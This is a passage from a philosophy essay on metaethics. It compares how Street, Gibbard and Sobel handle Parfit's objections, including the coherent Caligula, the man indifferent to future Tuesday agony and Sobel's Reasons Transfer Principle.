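Still, the claim in line 2 was about what Caligula has reason to do. Street's view allows the prisoner's friends to break down the door, but it gives the prisoner nothing to say that Caligula ought to listen to. Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, makes a similar complaint, arguing that Street cannot properly account for the authority of moral claims. We experience moral demands as coming from outside us. Kantymir notes that people feel guilty about a moral failure in a way they do not about wearing stained clothes to work.

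The fourth reply is for people who feel this. In the discussion of *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, a commenter called Angra Mainyu reports that Street wants us to set aside our linguistic intuitions about moral reasons when we ask what Caligula has reason to do overall. We may be right that "there is a moral reason not to torture" applies to everyone, because that is how we use the word "moral", but it would not follow that this reason counts for Caligula when he decides what to do. Similarly, the rules of chess apply to everyone playing chess, even someone with good reason to cheat.

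Angra Mainyu then asks what moral truths could be on this view. Hunting humans for sport seems wrong, or at least not good, whatever anybody's attitudes are. But in an earlier paper Street had argued against evaluative truths that are independent of our attitudes, and her examples included moral right and wrong. To hold both views, she would apparently have to say that moral truths are independent of our attitudes but are not evaluative truths in her sense, since they settle nothing about what anyone has reason to do. The commenter was undecided about whether this was a problem, and it may not be one. But it would mean that Street made morality independent of our attitudes by denying that moral truths in themselves give people like Caligula reasons to act, which is roughly Kantymir's complaint again.

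It isn't clear that ordinary opinion is against Street here. In *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, Hopster (2017) discusses experiments in which people are asked whether, when two people disagree about a moral claim, at least one must be mistaken. In one experiment, most participants classed first-trimester abortion as a moral issue, but they treated it as objective in only 15 per cent of cases. For robbing a bank to pay for a holiday, the figure was between 60 and 85 per cent. So people are more objectivist about some moral issues than others, and they would presumably be very objectivist about torture for fun. But these experiments concern whether an act is wrong, and Street only needs it to be an open question what reasons Caligula has.

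Her distinction therefore helps with Caligula, where it is easy to confuse horror at the crime with a belief about reasons, but it helps much less with an agent who will hurt only himself.

### The man who changes every Tuesday

Parfit's Tuesday man is also a different test of the method of imagining people in detail, because the pain is his own. Changing what he is like may therefore change what his pain is like, whereas the prisoner's pain stays the same however much we add to Caligula.

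Street distinguishes two ways of understanding him. In one, he is indifferent to Tuesdays only while they are in the future, as Parfit supposed in the passage that *Examples of irrational desires* (2007) reproduces. At midnight on Monday his attitude changes, and he is horrified at the operation he has booked. He would then cancel it if he could, so if he plans carefully, he will have hidden the telephone on Monday to stop himself.

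As Street points out, this man is at war with himself. It is almost as though a new agent takes over his body once a week and finds that the previous one has arranged to have him tortured. On her formula, he has reason to hide the telephone on Monday and, from midnight, reason to look for it. Readers may recoil because on Monday he is treating someone badly, even if that someone is himself, and their reaction would then be partly moral. Parfit could hardly dismiss this suggestion, because he argued in *Reasons and Persons* that great imprudence is morally wrong.

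But it seems unlikely that our reaction is only moral. The Monday man knows that he himself will be in agony tomorrow, and he remembers last Tuesday perfectly well. Many people will think his coming agony gives him a reason to change the booking, even if they have no view about whether he is wronging anyone.

### The man who is calm on Tuesdays

Street's other version of the man, whom she calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, including on Tuesdays. Through some strange course of evolution, he goes through a regular psychological cycle in which he periodically becomes detached from pain, and these periods happen to fall on Tuesdays. He still has the sensation, but he stays calm and does not suffer from it in the ordinary way, rather like a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals. He is equally unconcerned about the pain before and afterwards,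 so his attitudes towards it are consistent over time.

Indy now seems quite sensible, not crazy, if he books his operation for a Tuesday. This is the best example of Street's method working as she intends, because his preference stopped seeming absurd once we had imagined him in detail.

In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Chappell replied to Street that Indy is the wrong test case. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he could notice that he had stopped minding his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference therefore doesn't depend on knowing what day it is. What he feels on Tuesdays is different from what he feels on other days, and his preference may be a response to that difference. If so, he just prefers to have his pains when they won't make him suffer, which is hardly eccentric.

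### The man who cares about the date

Chappell proposes a third version to hold everything else equal. This man's psychology is the same every day of the week. He is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays, and he thinks of them as Tuesdays. If he mistakes a Tuesday for another day, pain feels as agonising to him as ever.

Suppose Indy faces a choice involving an experience machine, which can produce any experience its operators like. The operators can wait until Tuesday and give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself from the pain. Or they can wait until Wednesday and give him moderate suffering. A man who is truly indifferent to future Tuesdays must choose the intense suffering. Would Indy choose it?

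If he chooses Wednesday, he is being sensible, but then he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and just didn't normally suffer then. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to it, but he can no longer say that he won't really suffer, which was what made him seem reasonable. Chappell therefore thinks genuine indifference to future Tuesdays looks as irrational as before.

Street might defend the choice of Tuesday by imagining the man more fully still. People do care about dates for their own sake. An observant Jew who works on the Sabbath because somebody has tampered with her calendar may be upset when she finds out, even though the day felt like any other. So we might give the man a religion in which Tuesday belongs to the gods and people should not be concerned about what happens to them on that day. He does seem saner now, but that is because he has acquired something to suffer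 for, and Parfit had said that the indifference was a "bare fact". The same problem arises with the within-a-mile altruist, another of Parfit's characters in *Examples of irrational desires*, who cares only about people living less than a mile away. If we make sense of him by supposing that he loves his neighbourhood, he is no longer the man Parfit described.

Street faces a general difficulty, because the details that make an eccentric easier to accept tend to give him a reason we recognise or remove the harm we were worried about. Indy's calm removes the harm. Parfit could agree with everything Street says about Indy, because he thought that a sensation nobody disliked would not be bad. So the fuller description of Indy changes the case without giving us a reason to doubt the original intuition.

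### What Street can still say

Chappell does not mention another problem that the machine seems to raise for Street's formula. On Street's view, facts count even when the agent is ignorant of them, which is why the woman has a reason to board the plane. The man in the machine thinks it is Wednesday and is desperate for the pain to stop. But it is Tuesday, and he holds that pain on Tuesdays doesn't matter. Suppose he could end the pain by pressing a button in front of him. By the formula, he apparently has no reason to press it, even while he is screaming for someone to do so. This is harder to believe than anything the formula implies about his plans on Monday.

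The best answer open to Street starts from the claim that being in agony is partly taking oneself to have a reason to make it stop. If so, the man in the machine judges that he has a reason to end his pain, about as strongly as anyone judges anything. This judgment conflicts with his principle about Tuesdays, and Street settles conflicts by depth, so she can say that he has a reason to press the button. A critic may object that he would stop minding if he learned the date. Perhaps he would, but then he would be having a different experience, and he needs to decide what to do about the one he is having now.

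That answer works for Tuesday, but on Monday he is not in agony, and nothing in his standpoint counts against the booking. Street could count his Tuesday judgments as part of his standpoint on Monday, but then his reasons would no longer depend on what he values when he decides. Otherwise, she has to accept that he has no reason on Monday to avoid the agony, and she should say so without relying on the example of the calm and sensible Indy.

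Street can make this verdict easier to accept by imagining the man in detail. On Monday evening he packs a bag for the hospital, knowing exactly what is coming and no more troubled by it than most people are by a stranger's operation in another city. It is hard to find any fact he has overlooked, or any two of his attitudes that contradict each other. Imagining him this carefully should remove any feeling that he must be muddled. But Parfit's claim was that the man had a reason and did not respond to it, not that he was muddled, and we can still believe that claim however much detail we add. The detail weakens the intuition, since part of its force came from the suspicion of a mistake, but doesn't remove it.

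Street has since looked for something that could move even the eccentrics. In 2016 she argued that one conclusion about reasons follows from every practical standpoint. In a later talk, reported by The Bates Student, she drew on Buddhist meditation to suggest that people who enjoy an injured hiker's pain have failed to see that, as pure awareness, they are just as much in the hiker as in themselves.

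## Gibbard: coherent agents can still be condemned

Street thinks an agent's own values settle what that agent has reason to do. Gibbard, who invented the coherent Caligula, disagrees. He thinks we can say that Caligula ought not to torture anyone while admitting that Caligula may have all the facts right and never contradict himself. He can hold both because he is asking what people are doing when they call something a reason, or call an act rational or wrong, whereas Street is asking what makes something a reason for someone.

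### Norms and plans

His answer is a kind of expressivism, the view that such statements express a state of mind that guides action or feeling, rather than a belief that describes the world. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he proposed that to call an act rational is to express one's acceptance of norms that permit it. A man who says that his sister was rational to sell her house is endorsing norms that allow selling in circumstances like hers. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard recast the idea in terms of plans, so that to think someone ought to do something is to plan to do it if in that person's situation, even if one will never be in it. In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (2007), he mentions planning what to do if one were Brutus on the Ides of March.

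Gibbard later gave up the word "plan" because he had to keep explaining that he didn't mean it in the ordinary sense. *Weak and strong necessity modals* (Silk 2022), published in a volume of essays on his work, distinguished a weak "ought" from a strong "must". Gibbard replied in the same volume that his own "ought" was as strong as "must". In his later wording, when you think someone ought to do something, you demand it of yourself for the case where you are in exactly that person's position. "Plan" is still a convenient abbreviation for this.

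The person's situation includes their character. If you are determined to stay in bed, Gibbard can require himself to get up early for the case of being you, with that same determination. He isn't predicting what he would do, since in that case he would stay in bed. People make similar judgments about themselves when they decide in the afternoon that they must not drive home drunk, knowing that by midnight they will want to.

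Moral judgments also involve feelings. In his 2007 lectures, Gibbard suggested that to think an act wrong, and not merely silly, is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others. We can't choose our feelings, but such judgments influence them to some extent. In his example, he feels a flash of anger when someone takes the last piece of cake, but the anger may fade once he reflects that she had as much right to it as he did.

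On this account, people can make normative judgments without detecting strange facts. A complete biological description of a man helping a stranger would include his concluding that he ought to help. It would not include a further fact that he was right, but it would explain why a social animal with language has to ask what it ought to do.

### What the anorexic and Caligula are for

Gibbard uses the coherent anorexic to argue against definitions like Richard Brandt's, on which a rational desire is one that would survive full and vivid information. If "rational" just meant "what the agent would want if informed and coherent", the anorexic's wish to starve would be rational by definition. Anyone who knew that she was informed and coherent but still called her wish irrational would be misusing the word, like someone who called a bachelor married. But such a critic seems to understand the word.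 The critic disagrees with the anorexic about whether a thin figure is worth dying for, and the definition would treat that disagreement as a verbal mistake.

This argument does not show that the anorexic is irrational. Someone may still accept the norm that people should follow their informed and coherent desires wherever these lead. Gibbard only denies that the norm is true by definition.

In his lectures, Gibbard explained that calling conditions for judgment "ideal" already means planning to trust the judgments you would make in them. Suppose a father can rescue either his daughter from a distant canoe or two strangers' children from a nearer one. If you find that in ideal conditions you would say he ought to save his daughter, you can conclude that he ought to, but only because you already plan to trust what you would say in those conditions. We can apply this to the anorexic. If we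 still reject her conclusion after learning that she is informed and coherent, then we do not think that information and coherence are enough to make a judgment trustworthy.

The Caligula example comes from Gibbard's (1999) *Morality as consistency in living*, which discusses the lectures where Korsgaard tried to derive respect for others from the commitments of any reflective agent. Gibbard argues that Caligula's cruelty need not conflict with anything else he accepts, as it would have to if consistency alone required morality.

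Gibbard doesn't think consistency is easy to achieve. In his lectures he borrows an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which you have to play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. Most people would pay less to remove one of four bullets than to remove the only bullet. Classical decision theory implies that they should pay more. The four-bullet game is equivalent to an unavoidable round with three bullets followed, if you survive, by a round with two bullets, both of which you can pay to remove. Emptying a gun of two bullets is surely worth more than emptying it of one.

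Someone who meets all the demands of the classical theory acts as if she had given every possible outcome a score and was maximising the probability-weighted average score. But the theory does not fix which outcomes score highly. Caligula could give higher scores to outcomes with more screams and still weigh his risks as the theory demands.

### Condemning Caligula, step by step

Suppose Anna says, "Caligula ought not to torture that prisoner." She knows that the torture would serve no further purpose, and that Caligula would enjoy it and never regret it. She plans for being in his position, with his tastes and lack of pity, and rules out torturing the prisoner. Her statement expresses this plan. Caligula plans for the same position, his own, and rules out leaving the prisoner alone.

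Gibbard's definition of consistency shows where the conflict lies. It uses pairs (*w*, *h*), where *w* is a complete way the world might be and *h* is a complete contingency plan, which covers every situation anyone could be in and always permits at least one of the available acts. The content of a judgment depends on which pairs it rules out. "The prisoner is alive" rules out every pair in which the prisoner is dead in *w*, whatever *h* is. Anna's judgment rules out every pair in which *h* permits torture in the situation where *w* places Caligula, and Caligula's rules out every pair in which *h* permits him to refrain there.

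A set of judgments is inconsistent if it rules out every pair. Anna's judgment leaves many pairs, and so does Caligula's, so neither is inconsistent. Together, however, their judgments leave none, because *h* has to permit either torturing or refraining. They may agree on everything about *w*, including how much the rack hurts, in which case they disagree only about *h*.

Not every difference in attitude works like this. Gibbard can't stand asparagus and his wife loves it. When he considers being her and having her tastes, he settles on loving it too, so they have nothing to disagree about. But when he considers being someone who delights in torture, he demands a change of attitude. He thinks this is what it means to deny that torture is a matter of taste. It also lets an expressivist say that torture would be wrong even if he himself approved of it, because he is now rejecting torture for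 a case in which he would approve.

On Gibbard's account, someone who agrees with Street that Caligula has good reason to torture plans to torture in the hypothetical case of being Caligula. That plan is coherent, and Gibbard's theory of what "ought" means would allow him to accept it. He rejects it because of his own norms.

### The bullet Gibbard bites

Gibbard can therefore still say that Caligula acts wrongly and ought to stop, but he has to accept that Caligula may have made no error of logic or of non-normative fact. He makes the general point in his lectures, drawing on G. E. Moore. When two people disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake, the one who is wrong may know all the natural facts, grasp all the concepts and reason flawlessly.

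Gibbard concedes much less than Street does. She accepts that Caligula has good reason to torture, whereas Gibbard accepts only that we may be unable to argue him out of it. Parfit accepts nearly the same thing, since he never thought that the man indifferent to agony had made a mistake in logic or science. Of these philosophers, only Korsgaard needs him to have made one. Unlike Gibbard, Parfit believes in irreducibly normative facts, and he thinks Caligula is missing one.

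The three-line argument doesn't refute Gibbard either. Expressivism is a theory of what people mean by "reason" and "ought", and it doesn't imply that reasons depend on the agent's desires, so line 1 doesn't apply to it. Gibbard can accept line 2 even in the agony case. He writes that he weighs the chance of suffering against an act "on no further ground", and he can do the same when he considers the case in which he is someone who doesn't mind next week's agony.

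But expressivism doesn't support line 2 either. Gibbard said that his theory allows any coherent answer to questions of right and wrong. An expressivist with Caligula's norms would understand "ought" as well as Anna does. The explanation of why Caligula ought to stop must therefore come from Gibbard's moral views, and his account of moral language gives readers no reason to share them.

Judging that Caligula acts wrongly may also differ from judging that he ought to stop. If wrongness concerns which acts warrant guilt and resentment, someone might think that torture warrants both and still plan, all things considered, to go ahead. Gibbard left this question open in 2007. Howard Nye, in the 2022 volume, tries to connect the two judgments. He argues that an act is wrong only if it is fitting to feel obligated not to do it, that feeling obligated includes being motivated, and that to have a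 reason to do something is for it to be fitting to be motivated to do it. If he is right, it is a conceptual truth that everyone has reason to do what morality requires.

In his reply, Gibbard accepts Nye's analysis of wrongness. Many subjectivists want to call Caligula's acts wrong while denying that he has any reason to stop. If Nye's whole argument works, they can no longer do so. But a subjectivist can reject Nye's claim about what having a reason is, which doesn't seem much easier to accept than the conclusion.

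### Is a clash of plans a disagreement?

Parfit objected that people whose plans clash need not disagree. Two chess players who each plan to win can't both succeed, but neither has to think the other is mistaken. He thought that disagreement requires beliefs that can't both be true, so if Anna and Caligula differ only in their plans, she opposes him as one chess player opposes another but doesn't disagree with him.

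The chess players are a poor comparison because each is planning for his own side of the board. White can also plan to try to win if he is Black. Anna and Caligula are planning for exactly the same situation, and no complete plan could include both of their answers. Sepielli reports that Gibbard takes this "disagreement in plan" as a basic idea and uses it to distinguish people who merely do different things from people who think differently about what to do.

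Parfit can still ask why conflicting answers of this kind amount to a disagreement. One reply starts from Gibbard's point that nobody could carry out a plan without relying on earlier conclusions instead of working everything out again. If I decided this morning not to buy cigarettes and this evening I decide to buy them, I have rejected my earlier answer, and I need to treat the two answers as rivals in order to plan at all. This explains disagreement in plan within one life. It is less clear that I must treat Caligula's answer as a rival to mine, since I don't depend on his conclusions. Still, I can ask someone else what to do and take her advice, which would be hard to understand if her answer and mine could never conflict.

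Gibbard doesn't begin with the idea of truth, but he thinks he can account for it later. He holds a mostly deflationary view, on which calling a claim true adds little to making the claim. Anna can therefore say it is true that Caligula ought to stop, and that he is mistaken if he thinks otherwise. Parfit would call this truth in name only, because nothing makes Anna's claim true. I don't see how examples could settle this, since both sides describe what Anna and Caligula say and do in the same way.

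Sepielli mentions another of Parfit's complaints, that Gibbard leaves no difference between deciding what one ought to do and doing it. Gibbard answered that the two go together only in coherent agents. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon describes a man who is sure he must call his doctor but is too afraid of the diagnosis to do it. Gibbard used to say that such a man really thinks, "I must call, but not quite yet." More recently he has allowed that the man may fully believe he must call now, and be inconsistent in not calling. A torturer might likewise know he ought to stop and still carry on, but he would be inconsistent too, unlike the coherent Caligula.

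Parfit also thought that nothing would matter if there were no irreducibly normative facts. Reviewing *On What Matters* for the London Review of Books, Gibbard replied that if there are no such facts, either nothing matters or Parfit is wrong about what mattering is. It seemed to Gibbard beyond doubt that things matter, so he would give up Parfit's theory of mattering first. This is a good reply, and Parfit reasoned the same way about agony, where he trusted a particular judgment more than any theory that conflicted with it.

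Some evidence about ordinary opinion is less favourable to Gibbard. Barros (2019), in *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, cites experiments like those that Hopster discusses, in which participants more readily accepted that neither side of a disagreement had to be wrong when the two sides came from very different cultures. If people usually made plans for everyone's situation, cultural distance should matter less. But the participants may have assumed that people in a remote culture were in a different situation, and a large minority still insisted that somebody had to be wrong. As Barros says, nobody has yet asked such participants about a perfectly coherent Caligula.

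Barros, who sides with Street, thinks that much of what looks like disagreement with Caligula is really resistance. We blame him to show other people what we stand for, and we try to stop him because his acts frustrate our own aims. On this view, we should care less about him the further away he is. People may well behave that way, but Gibbard's account better explains how Anna can read about Caligula two thousand years after his death, when there is nothing left to resist, and still think that he ought to have spared the prisoner.

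### Why our norms and not Caligula's?

Street accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that expressivists can talk about mistakes and truth, but she objects to the consequences. Gibbard wants to say that torture would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it. He also believes that evolution and upbringing gave us our norms, and that different causes could have produced equally coherent creatures with Caligula's norms. Nothing in that history steered us towards norms that are correct independently of what we think. Street compares someone who trusts her own norms in these circumstances to someone convinced that she has won the New York Lottery when she knows only that she bought a ticket.

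The objection is awkward for Gibbard because he had used a similar one against Parfit. In the London Review of Books, he wrote that he could see why evolved creatures would get geometry right, since carpenters who bungle it spoil their work, but not how getting the normative facts right would have helped anyone reproduce.

Gibbard distinguishes intuitions in the psychologist's sense, which are confident judgments that rest on no further ground, from intuitions we ought to trust. To judge that we ought to trust an intuition is to plan to rely on it. Nobody can plan coherently without relying on some judgments of this kind, so we can't be expected to set them all aside until we have justified them from outside. But Caligula could make the same argument. He has to rely on his conviction that screams are worth producing, and he can no more justify it from outside than we can justify ours.

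The comparison with the lottery also assumes that different norms are equally likely to be correct, which Gibbard can reject. We know that a lottery ticket is unlikely to win because we know how the draw works. No draw decided which norms are correct, so we don't have to give Caligula's the same chance as any others. To judge how likely his norms are to be correct, we have to use our own, and by our norms his are terrible. This argument is circular, but any defence of our most basic standards might be.

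Perhaps Gibbard's best answer is to explain what it would mean for us to be wrong. When discussing humour, Gibbard says that believing certain people would improve my sense of what is funny means settling on responding as I will once they have influenced me. Applied to morality, this suggests we should worry about being wrong if some change we would now count as an improvement would lead us to share Caligula's norms. It is hard to think of such a change. Learning more facts or imagining the victim more vividly would surely move most of us further from his norms. This gives us some reason to be confident in our own, although Caligula could be just as confident in his, since he would count different changes as improvements. Street would say that Gibbard has now stopped talking about a truth independent of our attitudes. Gibbard could answer that by independence he only ever meant planning for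 the case in which our attitudes are different.

### When planners could be expected to agree

If normative judgments are plans, it may seem surprising that people agree as much as they do. *Convergence in Plan* (Schroeder 2018) distinguishes "high-octane", "low-octane" and "medium-octane" explanations for this agreement.

A high-octane explanation shows that anyone who understands a claim is rationally committed to accepting it, or at least to not denying it. Gibbard argues, for example, that every coherent planner is committed to accepting that two acts cannot differ in whether they ought to be done unless they also differ in some natural respect. Understanding the claim that it is wrong to torture people for fun carries no such commitment. According to Schroeder, people who deny it "aren't linguistically mistaken – they are evil."

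Low-octane explanations of shared judgments appeal to causes such as evolution, culture or popular novels. Torturing for fun is uncooperative and has no direct evolutionary benefit, which helps explain why few people approve of it. But a similar explanation applies to the belief, nearly universal for most of history, that we owe less to people who are far away, and Schroeder thinks that belief is almost certainly false. Agreement with this kind of cause is therefore poor evidence that the shared judgment is right, which is a problem for Parfit's hope of convergence. Gibbard never relied on that hope, and in his review he called the intuitions behind it plausible but "far from compelling".

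Schroeder's medium-octane explanations show that most alternative plans would defeat their own purpose. People agree about how to play noughts and crosses because anyone who wants to avoid losing can see that some moves are bad. They agree that "steal" doesn't mean "give a gift" because someone who used it that way would fail to communicate. Gibbard liked the approach but worried that it was circular when applied to meaning, since whether we have communicated depends on what our words mean.

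Schroeder offers this as an explanation of agreement about meaning, but it could also explain some agreement about morality. Most tyrants want loyal soldiers, a quiet capital and a long life, and cruelty puts all of these at risk, so they have grounds to accept some limits on cruelty, whatever they think of their victims. The coherent Caligula might spare a prisoner today to keep his throne and torture ten more next year. He would then agree with Anna about what to do today, but not about why, and the agreement would end once he was safe.

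The man who is indifferent to next Tuesday's agony is a more promising case. His plan doesn't defeat any aim he has on Monday, but it will defeat one he is certain to have on Tuesday, when he will want the pain to stop more than anything else. Whether this gives him a reason on Monday depends on whether an aim can count before the agent has it.

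## Sobel: keep the verdict about agony, give up the one about morality

Sobel thinks a subjectivist can agree with Parfit that future agony gives the Tuesday man a reason now. So Sobel, unlike Street, doesn't have to accept the counterintuitive conclusion that the man has no such reason. But he has to show that disliking a pain can give the man a reason on Tuesday without relying on objectivism, and that a reason the man will have on Tuesday gives him one on Monday.

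### Disliking as a source of reasons

Parfit thought that disliking a pain was not a kind of desire. We can dislike only the sensations we are having, but we can want to avoid a pain next year. Unlike dislikes, desires can be fulfilled. Someone who wants not to be in pain can get what she wants if the sensation stops or if she stops minding it. Parfit also held that dislikes give people reasons and desires never do. He concluded that subjectivists could not appeal to dislikes.

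Sobel replies that these contrasts separate disliking a pain from one particular desire, the desire not to be having sensations one dislikes. Disliking a pain could still be a desire of another kind. Someone who wants to smell a flower can't fulfil that desire by losing it, so not every desire has two ways of being fulfilled. Liking also comes in degrees, and Sobel thinks it is sensible to measure it by which of two experiences a person would prefer for how it feels, once she has had both and remembers them accurately. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that someone who had never been in serious pain might want it for its novelty without enjoying it. Sobel answered that this person wants the novelty, not the feeling.

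Sobel cares less about how to classify dislikes than about what the two sides dispute, which is whether things give us reasons because we happen to favour or disfavour them. Disliking something is a very clear case of disfavouring it. Parfit agreed that we have no reasons to like or dislike our sensations, so he traced the reason to escape agony to an attitude that nobody has any reason to have, which is how subjectivists think all reasons start.

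An objectivist could define pain purely by how it feels, as we might define pins and needles, without mentioning the person's attitude to it. Sobel (2005) argued against this in *Pain for Objectivists*. If pain is just a certain feeling, someone could feel it and not mind, and it is hard to see why that person would have a reason to avoid it.

Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, accepts that pleasure involves desire but denies that the desire supplies the reason. On his view, the reason comes from a whole state, an experience together with wanting it while it lasts. Sobel finds this hard to distinguish from subjectivism. If two people have the same experience and only one wants it, only that one has a reason to get it. Nothing about the experience makes it right to want, so the reason seems to come entirely from the wanting.

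### From Tuesday back to Monday

Sobel links Tuesday's reasons to Monday's by proposing the Reasons Transfer Principle: if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help yourself get it then. A woman who is never hungry at breakfast but always is by noon has a reason at breakfast to pack a lunch, even if the thought of food doesn't appeal to her then.

Sidgwick wrote that we often foresee a pain without feeling anything about it in advance. A vivid impression of the pain would change that for most people, but Sidgwick doubted that it would for everyone, and Sobel grants the point. Sobel therefore treats the principle as part of what it is to deliberate well, rather than as a prediction about what people will feel. Anyone who deliberates ideally cares now about what she will care about later.

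Subjectivists already accept a requirement of this sort. They think someone who wants an end has a reason to take the means to it, whether or not she feels like it. Nobody accuses them of objectivism for that, because the requirement serves whatever ends she has. Sobel says the same of the transfer principle, which gives no guidance until a person cares about something. A rule requiring everyone to help people in distress would be different, since following it might serve none of the agent's concerns.

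### Nine on Tuesday or two on Wednesday

Suppose the Tuesday man can have an operation that causes pain of 9 out of 10 on Tuesday or one that causes pain of 2 out of 10 on Wednesday. The numbers measure how intense the sensation is. Assume that a reason to avoid a sensation is as strong as the dislike of it, and that the reason is already that strong on Monday.

If he will mind the Tuesday pain as anyone would, his dislike will be 9 on Tuesday or 2 on Wednesday. On Monday he therefore has a reason of strength 9 against Tuesday and one of strength 2 against Wednesday, so he should book Wednesday. His present indifference doesn't weaken either reason. If only present attitudes counted, he would have no reason against Tuesday and a reason of strength 2 against Wednesday, so he should choose the worse pain. Parfit used this result against subjectivism.

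Now suppose that he will be calm on Tuesday, like Street's Indy. The sensation is still 9 but the dislike is 0, so no reason carries back from Tuesday. He should book Tuesday, because the count is 0 against it and 2 against Wednesday. Parfit would agree. The answer changes when the man's dislike on Tuesday falls below 2, however intense the sensation is. Chappell's dilemma for Street was about whether the man would really suffer. It doesn't threaten Sobel, whose verdict is meant to depend on whether he would.

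It is questionable whether reasons keep their full strength. Shemmer points out that people give very different weights to their future reasons, and that hardly anyone gives them the same weight as present ones. If rationality required full weight, nearly everyone would be irrational. But the Tuesday verdict doesn't depend on full weight. Suppose the man's present concern about Wednesday keeps its strength of 2, while the Tuesday dislike counts for only a fraction of its 9. He should still book Wednesday unless that fraction is below two-ninths. If the pains were 3 and 2, the fraction would have to be above two-thirds, so the discount matters much more in ordinary choices than in the case that worried Parfit.

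### Smith's charge of arbitrariness

In *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, Smith offered subjectivists another way to criticise the Tuesday man. As Sobel reports the argument, the man draws an arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than they could be. Ideal deliberation would remove the distinction.

Parfit replied that subjectivists can't call the man's distinction arbitrary. Most of us also draw a distinction when we prefer the milder of two pains. To explain why ours is sensible and his is not, we have to say that a pain's being milder is a reason to mind it less in advance, and that its falling on a Tuesday isn't. Both claims are about reasons that come from features of the thing we want or want to avoid, and Parfit thought subjectivists had to deny that such reasons exist.

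Sobel thinks that this reply begs the question. If the man will hate the Tuesday pain, that is a fact about the pain, and it can give him a reason to want to avoid it. His reason comes from the object of his desire, as Parfit required, but it still depends on his attitude. A subjectivist can then explain why severity matters and the date doesn't. Severity usually affects how much the man will mind the pain, and if the date doesn't, it gives him no reason to prefer Tuesday.

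The transfer principle also covers Chappell's more consistent man, who cares about no future day. Sobel also doubts the demand for unity. In *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* (2016), he wrote that having unsystematic values may be a fault but isn't a contradiction. He would count it as procedurally irrational only if it kept people from what they really value. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his own earlier account of what opens such desires to criticism and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

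### Is it still subjectivism?

One might suspect Sobel of quietly assuming an objective value, that of looking after one's future. Parfit suggested to him that a procedural requirement may govern what goes into deliberation but not what comes out, and the principle does govern what comes out. Sobel answered that subjectivists have always accepted some requirements on what comes out. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water, and we can say so without any view about which drink is best. If Parfit still refused to call the theory "subjectivism", Sobel would not insist on the name. He would still have a theory on which all reasons come from concerns that people have no reason to have, and Parfit's argument would not count against it.

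Heathwood has a more serious worry than the question about the name: a theory that counts future desires may have lost the arguments that made people subjectivists. The best-known arguments for subjectivism are about present desires. Williams, for example, argued that a reason must be able to explain what someone does, and a desire that begins on Tuesday can't explain a telephone call on Monday.

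Sobel replies that Williams required only that reasons be able to move someone who deliberates soundly. The dispute is over whether sound deliberation includes the transfer principle, so we can't use this requirement to rule the principle out. He also thinks subjectivists should drop the requirement. A woman who doesn't know something may have a reason to look it up even if she doesn't want to, and her fully informed counterpart wouldn't be moved to look it up because she already knows it.

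Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, relies on different evidence. He starts with matters of taste, where it seems clear that someone who likes chocolate ice cream more than vanilla has a reason to choose chocolate because she likes it more. This evidence suits a theory that counts future attitudes. She isn't tasting anything yet when she orders, and chocolate is the right choice because of how much she will like it when she eats it. If she had a whim to order a flavour she knew she would hate, most of us would say she had a reason to resist it. So the cases that make subjectivism attractive already involve something like the transfer principle, and subjectivists did not have to invent it to deal with agony.

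### Other people, past selves and future villains

Another objection comes from Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). We could tie people's reasons to what they want now, to what they want over a lifetime, or to what everybody wants. Nagel suggested that any argument for moving from the first view to the second would also take us to the third. According to MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001), Hume thinks that what makes an act rational varies from person to person and from time to time, while Nagel thinks it varies with neither. Sobel keeps the variation between persons but gives up much of the variation over time, so his position can look like an unstable compromise.

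Sobel answers that which concerns count depends on what sort of thing an agent is. If there were creatures that lasted only a moment, their reasons would depend on what they wanted at that moment. But people last for years, and next week's concerns, unlike a stranger's, belong to the same person as today's. So in Sobel's view it would be arbitrary to count only a person's present concerns.

Shemmer replies that this doesn't follow. My birthday in ten years will be mine, but I have no reason to celebrate it today. The example shows that a concern can be mine without that settling when it should count, though, as Shemmer acknowledges, it doesn't show that only present concerns count. To answer Parfit, Sobel needs only a principle that subjectivists can consistently accept, and he seems to have one. But someone like Street, who doesn't share the intuition about agony, will want an argument for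 the principle, and Sobel has given her little beyond its appeal.

If future desires count, perhaps past ones should too. Suppose a five-year-old wants to drive a fire truck when he is 50, but soon forgets about it. At 50 he surely has no reason to drive one. Sobel points out that the transfer principle leaves open which desires give people reasons in the first place. Perhaps only "now-for-now" desires do, meaning desires about what happens while one has them. If so, the child's desire never gave him a reason that could transfer, because it was about a time 45 years away.

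Shemmer calls this restriction ad hoc and says that it excludes most of what people want, such as going dancing tonight. The dancing case is easy, since anyone who still wants to dance this evening will then have a now-for-now desire, and the principle lets that later desire give them a reason now. A woman who wants her children to be happy after her death is a harder case, because she will never have that desire at the time it concerns.

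Future values that we now hate are a bigger problem. Suppose a gentle young prince knows that the throne will turn him into Caligula. On a subjectivist view he will then have reasons to torture prisoners, and by the transfer principle he has a reason now to prepare for the torture. Sobel sets such cases aside and admits that they need more discussion. Blocking the transfer whenever a person's present values oppose the future ones would avoid this result, but a man who hates his future self and wants it to suffer would then have no reason to spare himself agony, and Parfit's objection would return. A principle that transferred only reasons to avoid agony would protect both the prince's prisoners and the man who hates himself. Sobel notes that this principle would be enough to answer Parfit, but he suspects that it would be true only because of something more general. It would also raise the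 question of why agony is special, which objectivists can already answer.

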